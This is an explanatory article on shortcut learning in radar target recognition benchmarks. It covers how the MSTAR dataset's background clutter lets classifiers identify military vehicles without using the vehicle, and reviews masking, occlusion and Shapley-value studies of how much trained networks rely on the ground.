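# Shortcut learning and background bias in military target recognition benchmarks

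## Radar target recognition, the MSTAR dataset and what a shortcut is

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects a military object in sensor data or names its type. Much of the work on it uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along a flight path into an image of the ground and works at night and through cloud. A typical classifier receives a chip, a small image cut around one vehicle, and returns a label such as "T72" or "ZIL131". Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested these classifiers mainly on one public collection of chips, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which shows ten types of military vehicle. Current classifiers label about 99 percent of its test chips correctly, but some of that accuracy can come from the surrounding ground, the viewing geometry and near-identical training images rather than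 from the vehicle itself.

### How a radar image of a vehicle arises

An aircraft flies past the scene and sends radio pulses out to one side. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Delay alone can't separate two objects at the same distance, so the processor also tracks how each object's distance changes as the aircraft moves, and combines the echoes from a stretch of the flight as if one very long antenna had received them. The resolution, or finest detail the image can show, is c/(2B) along the line of sight, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth of the pulse. Across the line of sight it is λ/(2Δθ), where λ is the wavelength and Δθ is the angle through which the line of sight turns during the collection. MSTAR's radar worked in X-band, at a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, and had a resolution of one foot (0.3 metres), which requires roughly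 500 megahertz of bandwidth and three degrees of turn.

A radar image looks little like a photograph. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a steel plate acts as a mirror and reflects the energy away from the radar unless it faces the radar squarely. The strong echoes come from corners where plates meet and from the few surfaces that face the antenna. A tank therefore appears as a scatter of bright points, which radar engineers call scattering centres. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), a survey of methods tested on MSTAR, describes the usual model, in which the total echo is the sum of the echoes from separate reflectors, each with its own position, strength, shape and length.

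The same model explains why the points appear and disappear as the aspect angle, the direction from which the radar sees the vehicle, changes. A straight reflector of length L contributes an echo proportional to sin(x)/x, where x = (2πf/c) · L · sin(φ − φ₀), f is the radar frequency, c is the speed of light, φ is the aspect angle and φ₀ is the direction the reflector faces. The echo first drops to zero where sin(φ − φ₀) = c/(2fL). For a metal edge one metre long and a frequency of 9.6 gigahertz, that happens 0.9 degrees away from φ₀. Turning the vehicle by a degree therefore makes some of its brightest features vanish and others appear, so a classifier needs examples from all aspect angles.

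The vehicle casts a shadow behind it, a dark area that the radar beam does not reach. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks down. A tank 2.2 metres high casts a shadow 8.2 metres long at 15 degrees, 7.2 metres at 17 degrees and 2.2 metres at 45 degrees. The depression angle also changes where bright points appear in the image. The top of a turret is closer to the radar than the ground directly beneath it, so it appears too near, by about 0.6 metres at 15 degrees and 2.2 metres at 45 degrees. The same tank can therefore look like two different vehicles in steep and shallow views.

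The rest of the chip is clutter, the return from the ground and vegetation. Each pixel-sized patch of grass holds many small reflectors whose echoes add up or cancel roughly at random, which gives the ground a grainy texture called speckle. Speckle is random, but the clutter's average brightness and texture depend on how rough, wet and overgrown the ground is. Clutter and shadow together make up the background. However, the vehicle casts the shadow, and the shadow's outline carries some information about the vehicle's shape, so it is more defensible for a classifier to use the shadow than the clutter.

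### What MSTAR contains

MSTAR was originally the name of a research program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Sandia National Laboratories flew the radar in 1995 and 1996, with the first flights over Redstone Arsenal, an army post in Alabama. *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit* (Wissinger, Ristroph and colleagues, 1999) described a system meant to identify ground targets under "highly unconstrained" conditions, with any viewing geometry, any pose, and differing equipment and surroundings. The system relied on physical models of how radar scatters from a vehicle. Most later researchers took something much narrower from the program, the set of images that the two agencies released to the public in the late 1990s.

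The public MSTAR dataset contains ten vehicle types and a test object called SLICY, which most papers leave out. The radar imaged each vehicle from all sides, and each image chip is centred on the vehicle. The chips measure between 128 and 193 pixels on a side, and researchers usually keep the central 128 by 128. At a pixel spacing of about 0.2 metres, this crop covers a square of ground 26 metres wide, and the body of a T72 tank fills less than a twentieth of it.

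The usual test trains a classifier on chips taken at 17 degrees depression and tests it on chips taken at 15. Researchers call this the standard operating condition (SOC). In the extended operating conditions (EOC), one stated factor, such as the angle or the vehicle's configuration, differs between training and test. The full SOC split has 3,671 training chips and 3,203 test chips. The counts below come from Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, summed where a class includes more than one vehicle.

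| Class | What it is | Individual vehicles | Training chips (17°) | Test chips (15°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | self-propelled howitzer | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| BMP2 | infantry fighting vehicle | 3 | 698 | 587 |
| BRDM2 | armoured scout car | 1 | 298 | 274 |
| BTR60 | wheeled troop carrier | 1 | 256 | 195 |
| BTR70 | wheeled troop carrier | 1 | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | bulldozer | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| T62 | tank | 1 | 299 | 273 |
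| T72 | tank | 3 | 691 | 582 |
| ZIL131 | truck | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU23/4 | self-propelled anti-aircraft gun | 1 | 299 | 274 |

Eight of the ten MSTAR classes consist of a single physical vehicle, and the same fourteen vehicles supply both the training and the test chips, so a classifier that scores well on "T62" has learned to recognise one particular T62. The classes are also uneven in size. A program that answered "BMP2" to everything would get 18.3 percent of the test chips right, compared with the 10 percent that papers usually give as chance.

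Not every paper uses this split. A common smaller version keeps only one BMP2 and one T72, which leaves 2,747 training and 2,425 test chips. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 variants of the standard test with ten or three classes, so two scores of 99 percent on MSTAR may come from different tests.

Accuracy on the full split is about as high as it can go. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, on the 17-degree chips. It averaged 99.1 percent over three runs, or about 29 mistakes in 3,203 chips. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, also reached 99.1 percent. When networks with such different pretraining tie and only a few dozen errors remain, the test can do little to distinguish better methods from worse ones.

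### Why so much research rests on one dataset

Researchers came to rely on MSTAR early. AFRL's *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004), compiled in October 2003, has more than a hundred entries. Two decades later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies on radar target recognition still relied on MSTAR. The laboratory still lists the dataset on its public site, and researchers keep applying new kinds of models to it. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), for example, uses a model that answers questions about images in words.

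Part of the explanation is the money and labour needed to build a dataset like MSTAR. Someone has to obtain real military vehicles, park them in known positions, and fly a high-resolution radar around them at several depression angles. Images of an adversary's vehicles in the field can't replace these, because nobody can be sure what each one shows. Liu and colleagues spent nearly two years building a replacement, ATRNet-STAR, and it contains civilian vehicles. Other groups have avoided the expense by imaging models of military vehicles, as in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, or by simulating the radar in software, though simulated images differ from measured ones in clutter, speckle and how the vehicle scatters the radar signal.

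Secrecy also limits the public data, because air forces hold radar images of military vehicles that outsiders never see. Even a laboratory that wants to share its data may release only part of it. The SAMPLE dataset of paired simulated and measured images is one example. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the full set is open only to employees of US government agencies and their contractors. In Liu and colleagues' catalogue of fifteen radar datasets, only MSTAR and SAMPLE are marked as openly available and contain measured images of military ground vehicles, and SAMPLE's vehicles come partly from MSTAR.

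Once a dataset becomes a standard benchmark, it tends to remain one because researchers need to compare new methods with earlier results. In radar target recognition, those earlier results are on MSTAR, so a flaw in how its images were made carries over into hundreds of papers.

### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but is not the property the classifier is meant to recognise. For example, a team might image tanks in one field after heavy rain and trucks in another during a dry spell. Wet ground generally returns more radar energy than dry ground, so the speckle around the tanks would be brighter. A program could then label a chip "tank" whenever the average brightness of the pixels along its edge exceeded a threshold. It would label every chip correctly without using any vehicle pixels, including test chips taken in the same fields on the same days.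 But it would mistake a truck in a wet field for a tank.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. A rule that relies on the intended property keeps working. Both kinds of rule do well on a test set that matches the training data, so a good score there cannot distinguish them.

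They illustrated this with a small experiment, training a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the categories, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify by position and had learned nothing useful about shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task, and nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the right one. The network could have judged by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

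In MSTAR, the background is linked to the vehicle class, but the cause is less clear than in the stars and moons example. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list "background correlation" first among the dataset's flaws, and Shaya's network still classified 73.3 percent of the test chips correctly after he had blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels, vehicle included. Nobody is known to have put the tanks in one kind of field and the trucks in another. Liu and colleagues report that the collection covered three grassy sites and that most of the public images come from the same one, so the ground might not be expected to help distinguish the classes. Shaya notes that the details of the collection that might explain the link are not public.

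### Three questions to keep apart

The word "shortcut" can suggest that the background predicts the class, that the network relies on the background, and that the network will therefore fail in the field. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Geirhos and colleagues similarly distinguish between the opportunities for shortcuts in the data, the rule a network learns, and how that rule generalises.

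Whether the background carries information about the class is a property of the dataset and does not depend on the classifier. Researchers can test for this information directly with a background-only control, blanking out the vehicle in every chip and then training and testing a network on what remains. Accuracy well above chance means the background carries class information. A poor result is less conclusive, because another network might find information that this one missed.

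A network trained on whole chips could reach 99 percent accuracy using the vehicle, the ground or both, and the training data do not determine which. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have used the position shortcut that their simpler network learned. To find out whether a trained network relies on the ground, a researcher has to change the ground while leaving the vehicle alone and see whether the network's answers change.

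Whether using such a link harms performance on new data depends on where the system is used. Some links between an object and its surroundings are real and lasting, and a classifier that uses them may perform better. But a link that exists only because of where and when a test team parked its vehicles has no reason to hold elsewhere. In the invented example, the program works until tanks are no longer paired with wet ground. MSTAR's standard test preserves the pairing between vehicle and background because its training and test chips share the same clutter.

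## Naming the vehicle from the ground around it

The ground can identify a vehicle only if it differs between classes and, for each class, looks much the same in the training and test chips. A collection like MSTAR's can easily meet both conditions. Suppose a crew parks a T62 on a patch of grass and the aircraft images it from every side at 17 degrees depression. That yields about 300 training chips, roughly one per degree of aspect angle, all showing the same patch. If the tank hasn't moved when the aircraft returns to image it at 15 degrees, the test chips show that patch too. A ZIL131 truck parked 200 metres away would have a different patch around it, which would also appear in both its training and test chips.

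The patch also turns with the vehicle, so a bush eight metres behind the tank stays eight metres behind it whichever side the radar looks from. Almost every test chip has a training chip, taken within a degree or so, in which the bush appears in nearly the same place. A classifier that compares images pixel by pixel can exploit details like that. One that measures general properties, such as how patchy the grass looks, doesn't need to match them.

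### What is known about the collection

Part of this account rests on what researchers know about the dataset, such as that the same fourteen vehicles appear in both the training and test sets. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training and test images as views of a similar scene at depression angles two degrees apart, and all the scenes as flat grassland. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that images of one category often share the same background.

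Explanations for the link between vehicles and their backgrounds are conjecture. Shaya notes that the relevant collection details are not public, so outsiders can't check whether each vehicle stayed on one spot between flights, or why one stretch of grass looks different from another. Li and colleagues suggest that the vegetation differed in height, sparseness and water content. Ruts from driving the vehicle into place or rain between two flights could also produce the link, and nobody has established which of these explanations are correct.

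The BMP2s, BTR70 and T72s may have been imaged on their own set of flights. That would explain why, in the counts that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf give, each of these seven vehicles has about 230 training chips, while six of the other seven have 298 or 299. A classifier might then learn to recognise the flights, but that alone would let it label at most 861 of the 3,203 test chips correctly, or 26.9 percent, by answering "BMP2" for every chip from those flights and, say, "ZIL131" for every other chip. To score much higher from the background alone, a classifier has to find differences between the surroundings of vehicles imaged in the same campaign.

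Li and colleagues measured the signal-to-clutter ratio of the images. They divided the average brightness of the vehicle's pixels by the average brightness of the clutter and expressed the result in decibels, as 20 · log₁₀ of that fraction. A vehicle four times as bright as the grass around it has a ratio of 12 decibels. The ratio varied across the ten classes in much the same way in the training and test sets, which they treat as one sign of background correlation. However, two vehicles on identical grass would have different ratios if one reflected more energy, so isolating the effect of the ground requires removing the vehicle from the image.

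### How the controls work

A target-only control blanks out everything except the vehicle, the reverse of the background-only control. Both controls train a new classifier on the altered chips. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues instead hid regions from a network already trained on whole chips.

If the researcher blanks out the vehicle along its outline, the hole has the shape of a BMP2 or a T72, and the classifier may learn to recognise the hole. Shaya avoided this by blanking a square of the same size in every chip, centred on the vehicle. He also blanked the training and test chips in the same way. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that the network had never seen a black square.

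Shaya took a similar precaution with brightness. Researchers usually rescale each chip so that its darkest and brightest pixels fall at fixed values. If the vehicle's bright points entered that calculation, the grass around a highly reflective vehicle would come out darker than the grass around a dull one, and the vehicle would still affect the image after its removal. He therefore calculated the scale from the visible pixels only.

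This rescaling also removes most of the difference between a bright field and a dark one, because it stretches each chip between its 1st and 99th percentiles of brightness. A rule such as "wet ground is brighter, and the tanks stood on wet ground" would hardly work on these chips, so his network must have relied mostly on something else, such as the texture of the grass or the position of particular features in it.

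The target-only control does not fully isolate the vehicle. Shaya's network scored 98.5 percent when it saw only the central 64 by 64 pixels, a square about 13 metres wide, against 99.1 percent on whole chips. The body of a T72 fills less than a twentieth of the full chip, and so less than a fifth of the square. The rest of the square is shadow and nearby grass. Heiligers and Huizing (2018), in *On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning*, came closer by cutting along the vehicle's outline. Shaya reports that in their tests a network reached 97.2 percent with the vehicle alone and 77.0 percent with the shadow alone. The vehicle therefore holds enough information for a high score on MSTAR, but a network that sees the whole chip does not have to use it.

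### What counts as guessing

A background-only score means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing. Shaya gives the usual figure of 10 percent, which is correct for a program that picks one of ten names at random. But a classifier trained on blank images would still learn from the labels to answer "BMP2" every time, and would score 18.3 percent. This is the fairer baseline, because a classifier can reach it without learning anything from the ground.

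The choice of baseline matters most for weak results. A score of 73.3 percent is impressive against either baseline, at about seven times the 10 percent figure and four times the 18.3 percent figure. A score of 25 percent would look like a clear finding against the 10 percent baseline but a marginal one against the 18.3 percent baseline.

A classifier could also have a misleadingly high accuracy if it did well on the two large classes, BMP2 and T72, and badly on the others. To check for this, Shaya calculated macro-F1, which scores each class on both missed chips and false alarms, then averages the ten scores so that every class counts equally. Macro-F1 stayed within one to three points of accuracy throughout his experiments, so the large classes don't explain his results.

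The baseline accuracy from always giving the same answer depends on the version of the test. In the smaller split, which keeps one BMP2 and one T72, it is at most 11.3 percent, because no class has more than 274 of the 2,425 test chips. In the common three-class version, which keeps every BMP2, BTR70 and T72, always answering "BMP2" would be 43 percent accurate.

### Early warnings

Researchers had identified the problem by 2004. *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR* (Schumacher and Rosenbach, 2004) compared classification results on MSTAR with results on a dataset from QinetiQ, a British defence technology company. *Non-Cooperative Target Identification of Battlefield Targets* (Schumacher and Schiller, 2005) returned to the subject. According to Shaya's summary of both papers, several recognition methods reached high scores by using the identical clutter in the training and test images, and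 results on MSTAR should not be extrapolated to real conditions. Li and colleagues cite the 2005 paper as evidence that a classifier can do better than random guessing from clutter alone, without any target.

After researchers removed both the vehicle and its shadow from MSTAR chips, a type of classifier that predates deep learning still achieved more than 99 percent accuracy on the remaining clutter. Radar physics may explain why. A vehicle's brightest points can vanish when the aspect angle changes by a degree, so the same T72 may look very different in two chips. Grass has no large metal edges, and its appearance changes more gradually with angle. If the test chips show the same grass as the training chips, the grass may be easier to match than the vehicle.

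### Neural networks trained on clutter

Researchers kept using whole chips or large parts of them despite the early warnings. In 2017, *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* again pointed out that some methods classified MSTAR chips well with the targets hidden. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018) complained in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN* that the convolutional networks then setting records on MSTAR ignored the correlation between training and test clutter. Most of these networks used only the centre of each chip. Zhou, Wang and colleagues thought this removed much but not all of the clutter, so the networks might still score higher on MSTAR than they would in operation.

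A common crop of MSTAR images keeps the central 88 by 88 pixels, a square 17.6 metres wide. A T72's body fills about a tenth of it at most, so roughly nine-tenths of the network's input is still shadow and ground. Crop sizes also differ from paper to paper. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf count this as a separate flaw in how researchers use MSTAR, because each crop leaves a different amount of background, which makes scores hard to compare.

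Zhou and colleagues responded by removing the background clutter from the image chips before training. Peng and colleagues report that Zhou's group also trained a network on the MSTAR clutter alone, without the target or its shadow, and that it reached over 40 percent accuracy. That is more than twice what a classifier would get by always naming the largest class.

Shaya repeated the experiment with a much stronger network, ConvNeXt-Small, training it on all ten classes with three random seeds for each mask size. Its accuracy averaged 74.9 percent with the central 64 by 64 pixels blanked out. With the central 96 by 96 blanked out, it averaged 73.3 percent, or about 2,350 correct answers on 3,203 test chips.

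The larger square matters because the smaller one leaves part of the vehicle's shadow visible. A 64-pixel square reaches 6.4 metres from its centre. At 15 degrees depression, anything at the centre taller than about 1.7 metres, including a typical armoured vehicle, casts a shadow past the edge. Some of the 74.9 percent could therefore come from the outline of the shadow, which is a legitimate clue to the vehicle's shape. A 96-pixel square reaches 9.6 metres, enough to contain the shadow of anything up to about 2.6 metres tall at the centre. It also hides any nearby ground the vehicle disturbed and any stray reflections between the vehicle and the grass next to it.

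Only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, or about three metres, remains along the edges of the chip. The larger square removes more than 40 percent of the background left visible by the smaller one, yet accuracy dropped by just 1.6 points, hardly more than the variation between Shaya's runs. He concludes that the class information is spread through the clutter, not only next to the vehicle. A vehicle taller than 2.6 metres, or a high part near its far end, could still cast the tip of its shadow into the frame. A stricter control would also blank the strip behind the vehicle out to the edge of the chip. But shadow tips alone are unlikely to account for 73 percent accuracy when entire shadows gave Heiligers and Huizing's network 77.0 percent.

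Shaya also trained a small convolutional network from scratch and varied the size of the square more widely. This network was much less accurate on full chips, at 80.6 percent. Blanking out the central 48 by 48 pixels, which removed the vehicle, lowered its accuracy by only five points, to 75.6 percent. Accuracy then fell as the square grew, to 68.4 percent at 64 pixels, 64.0 at 80 and 61.8 at 96. At 112 pixels, only an eight-pixel border remained, a strip of ground 1.6 metres wide, and the network still scored 39.9 percent. Some of the early decline is probably due to the loss of the shadow, since a 48-pixel square leaves most of it in view.

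Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, and its exact percentages depend on his code and on one training recipe for each network. He acknowledges that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the code and the drafting. But the code is public, the runs agree closely, and the MSTAR finding, which Shaya presents as a reproduction, repeats an effect that other groups had already reported with other classifiers. His results from applying the same controls to a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, and to the radar-pretrained network SARATR-X have less independent support.

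### Why the scores range from 40 to 99 percent

The experiments on MSTAR clutter gave very different numbers:

| Experiment | Classifier | What it could see | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | Traditional classifier | Clutter without target or shadow | Above 99 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Convolutional network | Clutter without target or shadow | Over 40 |
| Shaya, ten classes | ConvNeXt-Small | Everything outside a 64-pixel square | 74.9 |
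| Shaya, ten classes | ConvNeXt-Small | Everything outside a 96-pixel square | 73.3 |
| Shaya, ten classes | Small convolutional network | Everything outside squares of 48 to 112 pixels | 75.6 down to 39.9 |

The choice of classifier explains part of the spread. Shaya gave two networks the same chips with the same 96-pixel mask, and ConvNeXt-Small scored 11.5 points higher than the small network. This may also be why the traditional classifier scored more than 99 percent and Zhou and colleagues' network scored over 40 percent. Both were given clutter without the target or its shadow, though other details of the two tests may have differed.

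The amount of visible ground explains another part. Showing less of it lowered the small network's score from 75.6 percent to 39.9. Where the smaller mask leaves some shadow in view, the score reflects both the vehicle and the ground, so the higher scores with small squares are harder to interpret.

The number of classes matters too. With fewer patches of ground to tell apart, a classifier has fewer chances to confuse two similar ones, and random guessing is right more often. Shaya used all ten MSTAR classes throughout, so his results don't show how large this effect is. The traditional classifier's 99 percent and ConvNeXt-Small's 73.3 percent come from different tests, so the gap between them isn't evidence that newer networks are less prone to the problem.

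The lower scores do not contradict the higher ones, because each score sets only a minimum for how much the ground reveals about the vehicle's class. Zhou and colleagues' 40 percent is therefore compatible with Shaya's 73 percent, and a better classifier might score higher still.

The 26-point gap between the background-only and full-chip scores does not measure how much the vehicle contributes, as Shaya's target-only control shows. One of his networks saw only the central 64-pixel square and labelled 98.5 percent of the test chips correctly. Another saw only the frame outside the 96-pixel square and labelled 73.3 percent correctly. The two networks had no pixels in common, yet both must have been right on at least 71.8 percent of the test chips, since their scores add up to 171.8 percent. For most of MSTAR's test set, then, either the centre of the chip or the distant grass is enough to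 identify the vehicle.

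## Measuring which parts of the image a trained network uses

Shaya's background-only network could identify the vehicle in an MSTAR chip from the grass, but a network trained on whole chips might still ignore the grass. To test this, researchers keep a trained network's weights fixed and measure how its answers depend on each part of the image. On MSTAR they have hidden regions of the chip, divided the network's score between regions with a formula from game theory, and drawn heat maps from the network's gradients. Most of these studies find that the networks rely heavily on clutter. The exact amounts are less trustworthy, because with each method, other effects can look like reliance on the ground.

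### Hiding regions at test time

Belloni and colleagues further trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network pretrained on photographs, on MSTAR's ten classes. It labelled 98 percent of the unaltered test chips correctly. They then blacked out one or two regions of each chip using SARbake, a public set of masks that mark the vehicle, shadow and clutter, and ran the same network on the altered chips. The table gives the percentage correct over all ten classes and for six of them.

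| Visible in the chip | All classes | BTR70 | BRDM2 | D7 | T72 | ZIL131 | ZSU23/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Shadow and clutter (vehicle hidden) | 27 | 29 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 4 |
| Vehicle and clutter (shadow hidden) | 65 | 98 | 13 | 15 | 94 | 74 | 72 |
| Vehicle and shadow (clutter hidden) | 33 | 5 | 9 | 87 | 17 | 34 | 99 |
| Vehicle only | 34 | 6 | 3 | 88 | 16 | 36 | 99 |
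| Shadow only | 16 | 2 | 3 | 80 | 0 | 48 | 4 |
| Clutter only | 23 | 70 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 4 |

Hiding the vehicle lowered accuracy by 71 points and hiding the clutter lowered it by 65, so the network seems to have depended on the clutter almost as much as on the vehicle. This dependence varied widely by class. The network recognised 70 percent of the BTR70s from the clutter alone but only 6 percent from the vehicle alone, whereas it recognised 99 percent of the ZSU23/4s from the vehicle alone and 4 percent from the clutter alone. For the T72 it needed both, recognising 94 percent with the two together but no more than 16 percent with either alone.

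These percentages measure how often the network recognised a class when it was present, but they leave out false alarms, so some of the high scores are hard to interpret. The network labelled 97 percent of the ZIL131 chips correctly when only clutter was visible, and Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may choose that class when it is uncertain. The class scores add up to the overall scores only on the smaller test set of 2,425 chips, where the ZIL131 accounts for nearly half of the correct answers from clutter alone. If those answers were a default, the network identified about 12 percent of the chips from clutter, rather than 23 percent. The D7's score of 80 percent from shadow alone raises the same doubt, because a chip that shows only a shadow is almost entirely black.

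Belloni and colleagues also looked for the parts of each vehicle that mattered most to the network's classification. They rotated and centred the vehicles so that all pointed the same way, then moved a black square of 11 by 11 pixels across the chips in steps of five pixels. At each position they recorded how many chips of a class the network still classified correctly. For the 2S1, BMP2, T72 and ZSU23/4, accuracy fell most when the square was near the rear centre of the vehicle, usually its highest part. For the BRDM2 and BTR70, accuracy fell less when the square was on the vehicle than when it was on the surrounding ground, which agrees with the table.

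Covering one small square of the image at a time misses redundant features. If the front and rear of a truck are each enough to identify it, covering only one doesn't change the result, and the map shows no important area. This could explain why Belloni and colleagues found none on the ZIL131.

Training also affects which parts of the image a network uses. A second AlexNet, trained without randomly shifted copies of the chips, reached about 95 percent accuracy. In some classes, including the 2S1 and the ZIL131, it appeared to rely more on the background than on the vehicle.

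### What a black region does to the network

Real chips contain no large areas of pure black with sharp edges. When accuracy falls after a region is blacked out, the cause may be the loss of information the network needed or the image being unlike anything in its training set, and the test cannot separate these two effects.

Blackening the shadow lowered accuracy by 33 points. Belloni and colleagues note that the shadow is already dark, so blackening it changes the chip less than blackening the vehicle or the clutter. Blackening also leaves the shadow's outline visible, and may even sharpen it. Some of the loss probably reflects the network's sensitivity to artificial black pixels, and the same sensitivity would inflate the losses for the vehicle and the clutter.

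In the "clutter hidden" row, blackening the clutter also effectively hides most of the shadow, because a dark shadow has almost no outline against a black ground. That may be why the vehicle and shadow together scored 33 percent, no better than the vehicle alone at 34 percent.

Belloni and colleagues propose filling the hidden areas with values that follow the distribution of the clutter. The choice of filling also matters outside radar. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared five explanation methods on three sets of aerial and satellite images and found that methods that hide parts of the image depend heavily on what replaces them. The same was true of measures meant to check whether an explanation is faithful to the network.

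### Dividing the score with Shapley values

The losses in the table overlap. Hiding the vehicle lowered accuracy by 71 points, hiding the clutter by 65 and hiding the shadow by 33, which adds up to 169 points for a network that scored 98. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide winnings fairly among players who win them together. Here the players are the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter, and the winnings are the network's accuracy.

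The Shapley value of a region i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of regions, S is a set of regions that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of regions in that set, and v(S) is the accuracy when only the regions in S are visible. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set. The formula amounts to adding the regions to a blank chip one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much accuracy rises when region i arrives.

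The Shapley values below are calculated from Belloni and colleagues' rounded results, since they did not calculate any themselves. The calculation also requires the accuracy on a completely blank chip, which is missing from their table and is assumed here to be 10 percent. The calculation for the vehicle is as follows.

| Visible before the vehicle | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gain | Weight |
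|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 (assumed) | 34 | 24 | 1/3 |
| Shadow | 16 | 33 | 17 | 1/6 |
| Clutter | 23 | 65 | 42 | 1/6 |
| Shadow and clutter | 27 | 98 | 71 | 1/3 |

The weighted gains add up to 41.5 points for the vehicle, 33.0 for the clutter and 13.5 for the shadow. These total 88 points, the full rise in accuracy from 10 to 98 percent, so the clutter accounts for 37.5 percent of what the network gained from seeing the chip. The 10 percent is an assumed accuracy for blank chips. A network gives every blank chip the same answer, which is right between 8.0 and 11.3 percent of the time on the smaller test set. Assuming any other accuracy in that range changes each region's value by less than one point.

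The method also measures how much more two regions contribute together than separately. When the shadow is hidden, the vehicle and clutter together add 18 points more than the sum of their separate gains. When the shadow is visible, the excess is 54 points. The average, 36 points, is larger than for either of the other pairs. This network mostly relied on combinations of vehicle and clutter, though its poor reaction to black regions would produce some of the same pattern.

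The values are more extreme for single classes. For the BTR70, the clutter contributes about 75 points and the vehicle 31. For the ZSU23/4, the vehicle contributes 92 points and the clutter −3. These figures assume that the network never labels a blank chip "BTR70" or "ZSU23/4", which is plausible because it recognised only 2 and 4 percent of these vehicles in chips that were black except for a shadow.

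### Clutter's share in eight networks

Li and colleagues applied Shapley values to eight networks, ranging from A-ConvNet, with 0.3 million adjustable weights, to ConvNeXt-Tiny, with 27.8 million. They split the network's raw score for the correct class, before conversion to a probability, among three image regions, so each region's share describes its effect on that score, not on accuracy. To hide a region, they replaced it with faint random noise, because a black region would look like shadow. A region that lowers the score has a negative Shapley value, so they calculated each share by dividing the region's value by the sum of the three absolute values.

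Clutter's share ranged from 27 percent in AM-CNN, a network designed for radar images, to 50 percent in ConvNeXt-Tiny. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the highest test accuracy of the eight networks, at 98.2 percent, so its reliance on the ground could not be seen from its accuracy. In A-ConvNet, clutter's share rose early in training, and Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network first learned differences between backgrounds. In seven of the eight networks, the strongest interaction was between vehicle and clutter, as in the calculation from Belloni and colleagues' results.

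They traced part of this reliance to the signal-to-clutter ratio, which is a usable clue because it varies between classes in the same way in the training and test images. In the training images, the average ratio ranged from 9.3 decibels for the BTR70 to 16.7 for the ZSU23/4. For the four classes with the lowest ratios, the vehicle's Shapley value in A-ConvNet was negative, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise helped the network recognise the class.

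To test the explanation, Li and colleagues removed the differences in this ratio. For each image they drew a new ratio at random, for example between 11 and 14 decibels, and multiplied every clutter pixel by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

where SCR is the image's original ratio and SCR′ the new one. If the new ratio is 12.5 decibels, the grass around a typical BTR70 becomes about 31 percent darker and the grass around a typical ZSU23/4 about 62 percent brighter. Vehicle and shadow pixels stay as they were. The texture of the grass also survives, because all its pixels change by the same factor.

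| Network | Weights (millions) | Clutter share before (%) | Clutter share after (%) | Test accuracy before (%) | Test accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9 | 6.6 | 95.7 | 90.3 |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1 | 11.2 | 97.2 | 90.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 24.2 | 92.8 | 77.6 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 23.9 | 93.1 | 83.1 |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2 | 22.5 | 95.8 | 90.8 |
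| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39.4 | 36.9 | 95.8 | 86.5 |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 98.0 | 93.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.7 | 45.3 | 98.2 | 95.2 |

The clutter's share fell sharply in the two smallest networks but barely changed in the three largest. Li and colleagues conclude that large networks can memorise the texture of the grass, which the re-weighting doesn't change. However, they started MVGGNet and the three larger networks from weights pretrained on photographs, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. Pretraining doesn't always increase reliance on clutter. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, it reduced that reliance and raised test accuracy from 55 to 98 percent.

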